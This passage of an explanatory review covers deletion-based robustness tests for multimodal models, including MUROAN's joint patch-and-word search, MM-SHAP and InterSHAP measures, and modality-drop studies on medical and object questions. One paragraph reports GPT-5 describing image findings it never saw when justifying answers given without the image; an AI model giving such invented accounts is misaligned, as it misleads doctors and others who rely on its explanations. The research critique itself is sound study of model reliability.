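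Small elements have the opposite problem. Deleting a random half of the pixels leaves the object's outline visible to a person, yet it generally lowered the networks' accuracy more than deleting half of the patches did. This can happen because scattered deletions damage more of the patches that a transformer reads. Suppose a transformer divides an image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the tester deletes a random half of the image in squares of the same size. If the squares line up with the patches, half of the patches stay intact. If the grid of squares shifts slightly both sideways and downwards, most patches overlap four squares and stay intact only when all four squares do, which has a 1 in 16 chance and leaves about 12 intact patches. If the tester deletes single pixels instead, almost no patches stay intact.

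The standard PatchDrop grid matches the patch grid the transformers use, which favours them over ResNet50. Naseer and colleagues checked this by shifting the grid. The transformers kept their general advantage, but the large model ViT-L lost much more accuracy than it had with the aligned grid. A comparison between architectures should therefore include at least one grid that matches neither architecture.

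In text, the amount deleted at once also affects meaning. Deleting "not" from "The room was not clean" leaves a normal sentence that supports the opposite answer, so a model that changes its answer has read it correctly. Deleting the whole sentence removes the information without reversing it. When deleting single words, testers should therefore check what the remaining text means, as well as whether it still contains the evidence.

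Deleting a fixed percentage of tokens still removes different amounts from short and long texts. DeYoung and colleagues delete the same percentages of tokens from every dataset, but 5% of an average e-SNLI text is less than one token, while 5% of an average film review is about 39. The smallest deletions may therefore remove nothing from one text and several sentences from another. Reporting both the number of deleted elements and their share of the input makes this difference visible.

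A tester can first find the passages or large image regions whose deletion changes the answer, then repeat the search on the words or patches inside them. This takes far fewer runs than starting with the smallest elements. It can fail when the decision depends on one word in each of several passages that state the same fact. Deleting any one of those passages then leaves the answer unchanged, so the tester never searches the words inside it.

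## Deleting parts across image and text together

A model that answers questions about pictures may base its answer on a certain image patch in combination with a certain word. Deleting only patches or only words can miss such a pair. Vishwamitra and colleagues built MUROAN (Multimodal Robustness Analyzer) to search patches and words together. It adapts Iterative Salience Occlusion, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska used on point clouds, to several modalities (kinds of input such as image, text or sound).

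### A common unit for patches and words

An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can a pixel, but they can remove either a word or an image patch, so a count of removed elements covers both. The count treats one word as equal to one piece of the image, so it depends on how finely the tester divides the image. If each pixel counts as a piece, a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pieces, and deleting an entire ten-word question removes 0.02% of the elements. If the tester divides the same photograph into 196 patches, deleting the question removes 4.9%. A search for the smallest deletion will therefore favour words when the image pieces are small. Vishwamitra and colleagues refer to "datapoints" without specifying their size. Reporting the share removed from each modality separately would make the figures easier to interpret.

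### How the search works

MUROAN treats a model as two functions, D(x) = M(Z(x)). Z turns the picture and the text into a fusion embedding, a list of numbers that summarises both, and M maps that embedding to an answer. Pythia summarises the picture with one network and the question with another, then multiplies the two summaries number by number. A late-fusion model adds them instead. MMBT, a transformer, processes image and word tokens together and uses the output for the first token as the fusion embedding.

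The critical set contains every element whose removal changes this embedding, whichever modality it comes from:

S = {xᵢ in x : Z(x without xᵢ) ≠ Z(x)}

A miniature model in the style of Pythia illustrates the steps. Its inputs are a beach photograph cut into three patches and the question "What colour is the umbrella?", shortened to two words. The first channel counts towards "red" and the second towards "blue". The model answers "blue" if the second channel is larger and "red" otherwise.

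| Element | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with the red umbrella | 3 | 0 |
| Patch with sand | 1 | 1 |
| Patch with a blue towel | 1 | 2 |
| Picture, total | 5 | 3 |
| Word "colour" | 1 | 1 |
| Word "umbrella" | 2 | 0 |
| Question, total | 3 | 1 |
| Fusion embedding (picture × question) | 15 | 3 |

1. Delete each element alone and recompute the embedding. Without the sand, for example, it is (12, 2). All five deletions change it, so all five elements belong to the critical set.
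2. List the combinations of critical elements, starting with the smallest. There are five single elements, ten pairs, and 31 combinations altogether.
3. Delete the combinations in turn until the answer changes. No single deletion is enough. Without the umbrella patch the embedding is (6, 3), and without the word "umbrella" it is (5, 3), so the answer is "red" both times. Without either, it is (2, 3) and the answer becomes "blue".
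4. If the result does not yet meet the tester's goal, recompute the critical set and repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds. The goal can be any wrong answer or a particular one.

No other pair changes the answer, so the minimum deletion set is one patch and one word. Deleting only patches, even all three, never changes the answer, and neither does deleting only words. A tester who worked on one modality at a time would record this model as perfectly robust. But the changed answer, "blue", is a sensible reply to the remaining input, which is a picture of a towel on a beach and the word "colour".

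### Nearly every element is critical

In the miniature, the first step ruled nothing out, and the same is likely in real models of this kind. The critical set is useful for PointNet because max pooling discards most points. Multiplying or adding two summaries discards nothing, and the networks that produce the summaries usually react at least slightly to every patch and word. In a transformer, the first token's output mixes values from all the others. Vishwamitra and colleagues state that an element of a transformer's input is critical if its value is at least as large as every other element's. This condition describes max pooling but doesn't fit their account of the first token.

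The definition therefore needs a threshold for how much Z has to change. Wicker and Kwiatkowska set one for VoxNet, but Vishwamitra and colleagues specify neither a threshold nor the fill-in value for the removed parts of the picture. A tester could rank elements by how far their removal moves the embedding, but M may respond more to some movements than to others. In the miniature, deleting the towel moves the embedding further than deleting the sand (3.6 against 3.2) but reduces the lead of "red" over "blue" by less (1 against 2).

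Vishwamitra and colleagues also present a theorem that their algorithm finds the smallest deletion that changes the answer. This guarantee, like the one for Iterative Salience Occlusion, relies on an exhaustive search. With 196 patches and ten words, all of them critical, there are 21,115 pairs, about 1.4 million triples, and about 10^62 combinations in total, but the experiments stopped after 500 rounds.

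A small critical set would make the search faster but would break the guarantee. In the earlier example of max(a, b) + c, deleting a or b alone changes nothing, so the critical set contains only c. Deleting c doesn't make a or b critical, so the search never tries the pair {a, b}, which is the minimum deletion set.

### Results on three models

Vishwamitra and colleagues tested Pythia on 1,000 questions from VQA, and two other models on 250 examples from Hateful Memes, where the task is to judge whether a picture with a caption is hateful. They compared MUROAN with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which perturbs only the picture, and the genetic attack, which only replaces words in the text. For these baselines, the last column shows how often the two attacks fooled the model when used together. All figures are percentages.

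| Model and data | MUROAN, success | Elements removed | Carlini-Wagner, success | Elements changed | Genetic, success | Both baselines, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, VQA | 100 | 1.16 | 79.77 | 93.99 | 49.30 | 86.45 |
| Late fusion, Hateful Memes | 97.25 | 16.93 | 59.11 | 99.86 | 0 | 59.11 |
| MMBT, Hateful Memes | 83.33 | 5.73 | 47.19 | 94.92 | 0 | 47.19 |

The search improved on the pilot with Pythia, in which covering 7.25% of each picture by hand changed half of the answers. The search changed all the answers with about a sixth of that share, though the pilot's figure counted only image elements.

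The comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack is much less informative. Attacks of this kind change nearly the whole picture, so a method that minimises the number of changed elements is bound to change fewer. Vishwamitra and colleagues write that they do not intend a direct comparison, yet they conclude from these shares that the baseline "vastly overestimated the robustness" of all three models. Carlini and Wagner also designed an attack that keeps the number of changed elements small, which would have been a fairer baseline.

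The success rates are also inconclusive, because the image baseline seems weak. In the pilot, projected gradient descent fooled Pythia nearly every time, while Carlini-Wagner fooled it 79.77% of the time in the main experiment. A tester using projected gradient descent would not have overestimated Pythia's robustness by this measure. Most of the published rates also can't be exact shares of 1,000 or 250 inputs (83.33% of 250 is 208.3), so the researchers must have left some inputs out, perhaps those the models had already misclassified before the attack.

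The three models are also difficult to compare. Pythia chooses from a long list of answers, and any new answer counts as a successful attack, while the meme classifiers have only one other answer to switch to. Between the two meme classifiers, the ranking depends on the measure. MMBT resisted more of the attacks, but successful attacks on the late-fusion model took about three times as many deletions. An appendix adds a third measure, the reciprocal of the largest divergence between a model's probabilities before and after the attack, on which MMBT averages 0.65 and late fusion 0.003. Vishwamitra and colleagues attribute the difference to MMBT's attention mechanism. But an average of 0.003 implies divergences of 333 or more, and a two-class model can reach that only by cutting the probability of its first answer to around 10⁻¹⁴⁵, so the calculation may be wrong.

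The biggest gap in the experiments is that nobody checked whether a person could still answer after the deletions. In the paper's opening example, Pythia changes its answer to "Nothing" after a few parts of the picture are deleted, which could well be correct if those parts showed the object in question. The published rates for memes also combine changes in both directions. A switch to "non-hateful" is often reasonable, because deleting a word can make a hateful meme harmless, but a switch to "hateful" after a deletion from a harmless meme is more suspect.

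### Is fusion at fault?

Vishwamitra and colleagues call their method a decoupling attack and conclude that the fusion mechanisms of all three models are vulnerable. In some successful attacks, deleting parts of the picture was enough, in others deleting words was enough, and the rest required deleting both. They illustrate each pattern but don't count how often it occurs.

Only the third pattern suggests a problem with how the model combines image and text. If covering an umbrella changes the model's answer about its colour, the question can't supply the missing colour, however well the model combines the two. An image classifier with no text input would fail in the same way. Even the third pattern can occur without such a problem, as in the miniature.

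Fusion is a more likely cause of failure when the modalities repeat the same information and the model still fails after losing one copy. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with small perturbations instead of deletions. Each model took three overlapping inputs, such as video frames, motion and sound for recognising actions in a kitchen. Perturbing any one input could outweigh the other two, and a model with all three did not always do better than one with only the attacked input. The researchers then froze the networks that process each input and trained a new fusion step to detect which input was inconsistent with the others. This raised robustness on action recognition by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points over earlier defences. Since only the fusion step changed, the improvement is good evidence that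 fusion was part of the problem in those models. An equivalent deletion test would show a model a picture of a red umbrella with the caption "a red umbrella", delete the umbrella from the picture, and check whether the model can still answer questions about it from the caption.

There is also a simpler explanation for why attacking one modality is so often enough. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, cite the MUROAN paper in passing and don't use its algorithm, but their analysis bears on its patterns. They consider models that place two summaries side by side and apply a linear classifier. Let m be the lead of the correct class, and let η₁ and η₂ measure how strongly a change in each modality can affect that lead. Any perturbation that changes the answer must then have a size of at least

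- m/η₁ if it affects only the first modality,
- m/η₂ if it affects only the second,
- m/√(η₁² + η₂²) if it affects both.

With m = 6, η₁ = 3 and η₂ = 1, these limits are 2, 6 and 1.9, so an attacker who can change the first modality gains almost nothing by also changing the second. A model that has learned to rely more on one modality tends to have a large η for it, and the imbalance grows if that modality is also easy to disturb. The limits apply to small changes measured by Euclidean distance, so they don't carry over directly to counts of deleted elements, but the same imbalance could explain why deleting from the image alone often works.

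### How much each modality contributes

A tester can measure a model's preference for one modality without waiting for its answers to change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, mask random combinations of patches and words together and estimate each element's Shapley value, or average effect on the output. If Φ_T is the sum of the absolute values for the words and Φ_I the sum for the patches, the text share is

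T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

For example, if the words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and the patches have values of 0.4 and 0.2, the text share is 0.4/1.0, or 40%. Parcalabescu and Frank blacken deleted patches and replace deleted words with a mask token. They also divide the image into more patches when the text is longer, so that the two modalities have similar numbers of elements. This deals with the unit problem that MUROAN does not address, though matching the numbers is still a choice.

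Measuring how far accuracy falls when a modality is missing can mislead. Suppose a model correctly reports that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. With the picture deleted, the model will still report a mismatch and still be right, so accuracy doesn't fall even though the model needed the picture for its first answer. The drop in accuracy also misses a modality that the model used but misread. MM-SHAP instead works from the model's output, whether or not the answer is right.

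When matching pictures with captions, LXMERT relied more on the image (its text share was 35.5%), CLIP relied on both about equally (50.3%), and four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text (56.6% to 64.1%). *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) later extended the method to models that write out their answers. The table compares the earlier and later models on VQA.

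| Model | Type | Text share on VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | picks an answer | 51.5 |
| ALBEF | picks an answer | 66.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | writes an answer | 85 |
| BakLLaVA | writes an answer | 87 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | writes an answer | 89 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | writes an answer | 97 |

The models that write answers depend far more on text, though the figures for them come from only 100 questions each, and the newest dates from August 2024. When these models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. The text includes the prompt, and deleting words from it can leave the model without a clear task, which changes the output whatever the picture shows. A text share of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the picture is irrelevant to 97% of the answers.

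Text shares also can't show whether a model combines the modalities or just adds up separate clues. InterSHAP, a related measure, addresses this by comparing four outputs: with both modalities, with each alone and with neither. The interaction is

f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither).

In the beach example, "red" leads "blue" by 12 when the model has both inputs. Deleting either the whole picture or the whole question brings both channels to 0, so the interaction is 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12, and all of the model's behaviour comes from combining the two inputs. A model that added 6 from the picture to 6 from the question would have an interaction of 0. If each modality counts as a single element, both models have a text share of 50%. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) points out that a negative interaction suggests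 redundancy, because the two inputs together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

Measured interactions are small. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that interaction accounted for 0.25% and 3.81% of the behaviour of ordinarily trained models on the meme datasets MUTE and MAMI. After training meant to increase interaction, the figures were 8.91% and 6.73%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives values between 1.34% and 7.32% on a humour dataset and a medical one. If the models that Vishwamitra and colleagues tested were similar, a decoupling attack had little coupling to break, and most of their successes probably came from removing clues that the models used separately. Nobody seems to have measured InterSHAP on those models, though, and Pythia may well score higher because it multiplies its two summaries.

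### Joint deletion in newer models

Most deletion tests on newer models still alter one modality at a time. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) masked parts of the picture and left the question unchanged. *When Language Overrules* (2025) removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, using attention to choose which to keep, and found that accuracy on a benchmark of college-level questions stayed about the same. But accuracy was only 33.70%, so many of the correct answers may not have depended on the picture.

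*Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) deletes 10% to 70% of the words of one kind (attributes, relations or numbers) from captions and tests whether a model can still find the matching picture. Deleting one kind at a time shows which kind of detail the model relies on. However, deleting "red" from "a red umbrella" makes the caption fit more pictures, so a model that retrieves a different umbrella may not be wrong. The paper also tracks whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy, which is a better test when several pictures fit.

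MUROAN's split into Z and M is also harder to apply to newer models. LLaVA models mix image and word tokens in every layer of the language model, so no single layer is the obvious fusion embedding. The choice matters because *ConsensusDrop* (2026) found that scores from the vision encoder and from the interaction with the text rank the same patches differently. The vision encoder's ranking was the better starting point, and the text-based scores mainly corrected the ranking of particular patches.

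*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents the recent method closest to MUROAN's joint search. It applies to CLIP and its successor SigLIP-2, which score how well a picture and a caption match. The method masks patches and words together and fits a formula that predicts the matching score from the elements that remain. The formula has one term for each element and one for each pair. In the beach example, the lead of "red" falls from 12 to 3 without the umbrella patch, to 2 without the word "umbrella" and to −1 without both. With everything else in place, the pair's term would be 12 − 3 − 2 + (−1) = 6. For the towel patch and the same word, it would be 12 − 11 − 2 + 3 = 2. High pair terms show which patches and words the model uses together, which can't be seen from separate influence scores. *MultiSHAP*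 (2025) likewise builds a table of interaction scores between every patch and every word.

Baniecki and colleagues also address the problem that heavily masked inputs look unlike anything in the training data. Their method keeps each element with probability p, and setting p above 0.5 gives more weight to inputs that are mostly intact. In their tests on photographs with captions or class labels, formulas with pair terms did better than single-element scores on deletion curves extended to pairs. A tester can also use the fitted formula to choose candidate groups of elements to delete without further runs of the model. The tester would still have to delete each group and run the model to see whether its decision changes, because the formula only approximates a matching score.

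The number of pairs is manageable for one input. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, including 5,880 that join a patch to a text token. Sampling also takes less computation with CLIP, because it processes the picture and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. A tester can process 100 masked pictures and 100 masked captions once each, then compare every picture with every caption to get 10,000 scores. A model that combines image and text from its first layers would need 10,000 full runs to produce the same scores.

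## Removing a whole modality

The coarsest deletion takes away one input entirely, such as the picture that comes with a question, the soundtrack of a video or a car's camera feed. It needs no influence scores and no search, because a model with two inputs allows only two such deletions. Testers measure the result as the modality drop, which for an input m is

drop(m) = accuracy with all inputs − accuracy without m.

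A large drop in performance means the model was using the missing input or reacts badly to whatever replaces it. A small drop is harder to interpret. The model may be robust because its other inputs contain the same information, or it may never have used the missing input.

### Two readings of a small drop

The table gives made-up accuracies for three models that answer four-option questions about photographs with captions. The question and its options always stay in the input.

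| Model | Picture and caption (%) | Caption only (%) | Picture only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 85 | 25 |
| B | 90 | 86 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 90 | 86 | 86 | 84 |

Removing the picture lowers each model's score by 4 percentage points. Model A is robust, since it can answer from either input. Model B gets almost everything from the caption and hardly uses the picture. Model C needs neither input, because the questions or their options reveal the answers. That is mainly a fault of the benchmark, and a tester can confirm it by training a separate model on the questions alone. If that model also scores about 84%, the benchmark hardly tests vision, whichever model is being tested.

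The significance of a drop in accuracy also depends on how well guessing would do. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that falls from 40% to 30% has lost two thirds of its lead over guessing.

Even for model A, the table shows only that the picture is enough when the caption is missing. To find out which input the model follows when it has both, a tester has to make them conflict, for example by swapping in a picture that contradicts the caption.

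### Medical questions without the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran this test at Microsoft Research on two sets of multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a tissue slide. The table gives the accuracy of six models in per cent.

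| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | Drop | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 | 67.56 | 13.33 | 86.59 | 82.91 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 | 65.01 | 14.94 | 84.84 | 74.93 | 9.91 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.89 | 67.03 | 13.86 | 84.75 | 82.65 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.91 | 66.49 | 9.42 | 80.50 | 78.40 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 | 37.28 | 29.62 | 69.90 | 68.90 | 1.00 |
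| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.16 | 25.30 | 7.86 | 38.20 | 32.60 | 5.60 |

Every model lost less on JAMA than on NEJM, with average losses of 4.1 and 14.8 points. Both halves of the table cover the same models, so this difference comes from the benchmarks. Many JAMA questions can probably be answered from the case description alone. The differences within a column come from the models. On JAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost three times as much as GPT-5, although their scores with images were within 2 points of each other.

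GPT-4o had the largest drop on one benchmark and the smallest on the other, so neither drop alone measures how much it depends on images. Part of its NEJM drop comes from refusals, which count as wrong answers.

### Questions that need the picture

Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text is often just "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options. Without the image, GPT-5 still answered 37.71% correctly (down from 66.28% with it), Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.14% (from 67.42%), o3 37.71% (from 61.71%) and o4-mini 33.71%.

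Guessing would give 20%, and with 175 questions, 37.71% is far too high to be luck. A model that knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about that. GPT-4o scored just 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, even though the prompt had told the models to reply only with one of the options. Declining is the right response when the evidence is missing, but a leaderboard would rank GPT-4o last for it.

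Gu and colleagues ran three more tests to find out where the correct answers came from. In the first, they shuffled the answer options. Without the image, accuracy fell to 32.00% for GPT-5, 33.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.42% for o3. They take this as a sign that the models rely on an option's position in the list. The evidence is thin, because the shuffle led GPT-5 to get ten fewer questions right without the image but eight more with it, and Gu and colleagues say that increase may be random variation.

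The second test, which is more convincing, replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly chance level. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes unrelated options easy to rule out. The original wrong options must therefore have been helping the models find the right one. A model that had memorised only the correct diagnosis for a question should still pick it out among unrelated ones. However, it may have memorised the whole set of options from a published copy of the question, because when the text asks only for the diagnosis, the options are all it can recognise.

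A variant replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest choice without the image, but accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. Guessing among four options instead of five raises the success rate from 20% to 25%, so most of the increase would be expected if the models never considered "Unknown".

In the third test, the researchers replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to associate particular images with particular answers and don't really interpret them. But a model that ignored the new image would have scored close to zero, and GPT-5 chose the answer that matched it about half the time. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. Knowing how often the models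 kept the original diagnosis would help separate these explanations, because a model that can't read the new image should spread its mistakes over all the wrong options.

A model's explanation doesn't reliably reveal that an input was missing. When asked to justify answers it had given without an image, GPT-5 sometimes described visual findings it couldn't have seen. A doctor who read only such an explanation couldn't tell that the scan had failed to load.

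### Hiding the object in question

Removing the whole picture can't show which part of it a model was using. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *DecisionRobust*, went from removing whole pictures to removing single objects. They tested seven open models on three benchmarks. POPE asks whether a named object is in the picture, MME asks other yes-or-no questions, and A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that also need general knowledge.

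The paper first replaced each picture with a black one. Accuracy on POPE and MME was then between 50% and 57%, which is near chance. The paper reports that every model fell to near chance, but this isn't true of A-OKVQA, which offers four options. Chance there is 25%, and the models scored between 38% and 51%, so nearly half of that benchmark may not need the picture.

The 50% score on POPE is also misleading, because six of the seven models responded sensibly to the black pictures. In a version of the test that also allowed "unknown" as an answer, five of them said "no" to practically every question about a black picture, and InternVL3-8B said "no" to most and "unknown" to the rest. "No" is correct for a black picture, but the scoring still uses the answers for the original pictures. Half of POPE's questions are about objects absent from those pictures, so always saying "no" scores 50%,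 the same as guessing.

The benchmark's even split between present and absent objects also makes partial deletions look mild. With three quarters of each picture blacked out, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 97% to 77%, and Lan and colleagues regard declines of this size as disproportionately small. Blacking out a picture rarely makes an absent object seem present, and the model still answered correctly for 96% of the absent objects. But it found only 58% of the objects that were present in the original pictures, down from 95%. Averaging the two halves of the benchmark therefore hid almost half of the 37-point drop on present objects.

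The more precise tests use only questions whose correct answer is "yes". One program found the object, another traced its outline, and the researchers then altered it in three ways:

- They blacked out the object's exact outline.
- They blacked out the whole rectangle around it.
- They had an image generator replace it with a different object.

The table shows how often each model still said "yes", in per cent. (They did the replacement only on POPE, and report no figure for Molmo.)

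| Model | POPE, intact | Outline black | Rectangle black | Object replaced | MME, intact | Outline black | Rectangle black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 | 83 | 59 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 | 85 | 65 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 | 80 | 60 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 | 83 | 64 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 | 79 | 59 | 45 |
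| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 | 74 | 48 | 20 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | – | 82 | 54 | 27 |

The outline test probably overstates how much the models ignore the object. A blacked-out area in the shape of a baseball glove still shows that a glove was there, as the sunglasses did in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment. The rectangle removes that clue, and the models answered "yes" less often in every case.

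When a black rectangle covers the object, the right answer is debatable because the object is hidden rather than absent. A person who sees a baseball player with a black box over one hand may reasonably guess that it hides a glove. Replacing the object with a different one removes this doubt, because the answer should then be "no". The six models still said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, which is the paper's best evidence of insensitivity. All six said "yes" less often after a replacement than after a black rectangle, so they do take some account of what they see in that part of the image.

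When the rectangle was black, the seven models' average rate of "yes" fell from 81% to 34% on MME and from 96% to 62% on POPE. The drop was smaller on POPE, evidently because the surroundings in its pictures provide more clues to the answer. On A-OKVQA, the averages were 85% on intact pictures, 73% with the outline black and 68% with the rectangle black. Lan and colleagues label these as rates of "yes" too, but they are probably shares of correct answers, because the figures for intact pictures exactly match the models' accuracies on that benchmark.

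### What the rest of the scene contributes

A yes-or-no answer can stay the same while the model's support for it weakens. Lan and colleagues therefore calculated a decision margin for the POPE questions whose answer is "yes":

Δ = ln p(yes) − ln p(no),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. A margin of 0 means that the model is undecided, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

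| Picture | Average margin | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.56 | 0.93 |
| Outline black | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| Rectangle black | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| All black | −0.14 | 0.47 |

Reading the table upwards from the black picture shows roughly where the support comes from. Adding the scene without the object's rectangle raises the margin by 1.28. Restoring the area around the object, along with its outline, adds 1.06. The object's own pixels add the remaining 2.36, about half of the total. The split would change if the parts were restored in a different order, but the models did not ignore the object. If they had, blacking out its outline would have raised the margin about as often as it lowered it, but the margin fell in 86% of cases.

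These averages aren't broken down by model and can't describe every model equally well. After a replacement, the median margin was 0.94, so the answer was still "yes" in more than half of the cases. That fits LLaVA-1.5-7B but not the three Qwen models, which answered "yes" in about a third of cases or fewer.

Whether a model should use an object's surroundings depends on the task. A benchmark meant to test whether a model sees a particular object fails if the model can answer from a picture of the room alone. A pedestrian detector should use context, because a pair of legs under a parked van is good evidence of a person. Using context becomes a fault when the model gives it so much weight that it overrides visible evidence to the contrary.

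When the entire picture is black, a model can't use the surroundings to infer what is missing, and models differ widely in how they describe it. On AMBER, a benchmark of free descriptions, 99.9% of Gemma-3-12B's responses to black pictures named at least one object that wasn't there. The rate was 95.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and zero for InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B. Every model received the same pictures, so these differences come from the models, although Lan and colleagues warn that the automatic scoring may have exaggerated the extremes.

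### When one input decides

Some models have several inputs but rely almost entirely on one. *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied models that use the words, voice and face of a speaker in a short video to judge whether the speaker is expressing a positive or negative opinion. Removing the words sharply reduced the performance of one of these models, MISA, while removing the voice or the face made no statistically significant difference.

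They then tested five models on two datasets. In a random 30% of the test clips, they deleted the words by setting the model's internal summary of them to zeros. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On the smaller dataset, MOSI, the five models scored between 82.25 and 86.02 with all inputs, and the deletions lowered their scores by 9.37 to 12.17 points.

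These losses look moderate because 70% of the clips were intact. If the whole loss falls on the other 30%, MISA's loss of 11.53 points corresponds to about 38 points on those clips, which would reduce its score there from 82 to around 44. This is an estimate because F1 doesn't average exactly across groups. The same calculation puts the other four models between about 42 and 55, no better than guessing between two answers.

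MISA didn't need the voice and face when it had the words, but it could do almost nothing with them alone, so it resembles model B in the first table. Its small drop for the voice is therefore no sign of robustness, and a system built on it would fail whenever speech recognition failed. Some of the damage may come from the zeros, which the models had never been given in training, but Hazarika and colleagues found drops of similar size on most models when they added random noise to the summary instead.

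This experiment can't show whether the models or the data are responsible. People often express an opinion mainly through words, and if their voices carry little information, a model should ignore them. A tester could find out by training a separate model on voice and face alone. If that model did well, voice and face contained useful information that the combined model had failed to use.

### Worse than a model that never had the image

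A model may neglect one of its inputs, but a model that has learned to depend on two inputs can also do worse when given only one of them than a model trained on that one alone. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions: a model trained and tested on text and images, a model trained and tested on text alone, and the first model tested without its images. It used nine model designs and three datasets, for a total of 27 comparisons.

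The model trained on text alone beat the model whose images had been removed in all 27 comparisons. The table shows four of these, scored in F1, and a further test on A-OKVQA, scored in per cent correct. In cross-attention, each input's network reads from the other's, while concatenation places the two summaries side by side.

| Model and data | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, image removed |
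|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |
| Cross-attention, Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| Concatenation, IU-XRay | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 |
| Cross-attention, A-OKVQA | 50.79 | 47.17 | 38.94 |

The middle column splits the modality drop into two parts. On A-OKVQA, the drop is 11.85 points. Only 3.62 of them reflect the value of the image, since a model trained on text alone reaches 47.17%. The other 8.23 points are lost because the model was trained with an image and then tested without it. Across the 27 comparisons, the average drop is 4.74 points, and about 3.3 of those come from this second part. Treating the whole drop as the value of the image would overstate that value more than threefold.

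Individual results vary widely around the averages. In 11 of the 27 comparisons, the text-trained model led by less than a point, which is often within the variation between training runs. In the table's chest X-ray example, most of the drop in performance came from losing the information in the image.

F1 scores also need their own baseline. On a balanced test set, a classifier that always answers "hateful" has an F1 of about 67, and most of the Hateful Memes scores lie between 65 and 69, so they carry little information about either input. On SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, a cross-attention model trained on pictures alone scored 68.74 in all three runs, so it had probably learned to give one answer to everything. The jointly trained model scored lower, at 66.35, without its images.

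SNLI-VE's second weakness is that the wording of its sentences reveals many of the answers, a known problem that Sui and colleagues acknowledge. A model shouldn't be able to tell whether a picture supports a sentence without seeing the picture, yet the text-trained models in the table scored 81.85 and 77.51. The high text-only score therefore reflects this flaw in the benchmark, but the drop from 81.85 to 66.35 is still evidence about the model.

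A toy classifier shows how such a fall in accuracy can happen. It adds a score from the text and a score from the image, each between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if the total is above 1. If the image is blank, the image score is 0, so the total can't exceed 1 and the classifier always answers "no". A model trained on text alone would have a threshold of about 0.5, so its answer would still depend on the text. The text contains the same information in both cases, but the first model's threshold was set for inputs that include an image.

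Sui and colleagues looked for such dependence inside the networks. They compared layers of each jointly trained model with the same layers of its text-only twin, found the main input features that each layer responds to, and measured the average angle between the two sets. An angle of zero means the layers respond to the same features. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the angle was 16.0° in a layer that mixes text and image but 1.95° in the final classifier. Over all 27 comparisons, larger angles in the mixing layers correlated with larger modality drops (0.91 after scaling within each family of models).

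A correlation can't show that the rotation causes the loss, but an intervention gives some evidence that it does. Rotating one layer three quarters of the way back to the text-only twin raised this model's score without images from 66.35 to 74.41, about half of the gap to the text-trained model, and barely changed its score with images. On BLIP-2, the same repair added 0.01 points, so the explanation is unproven there.

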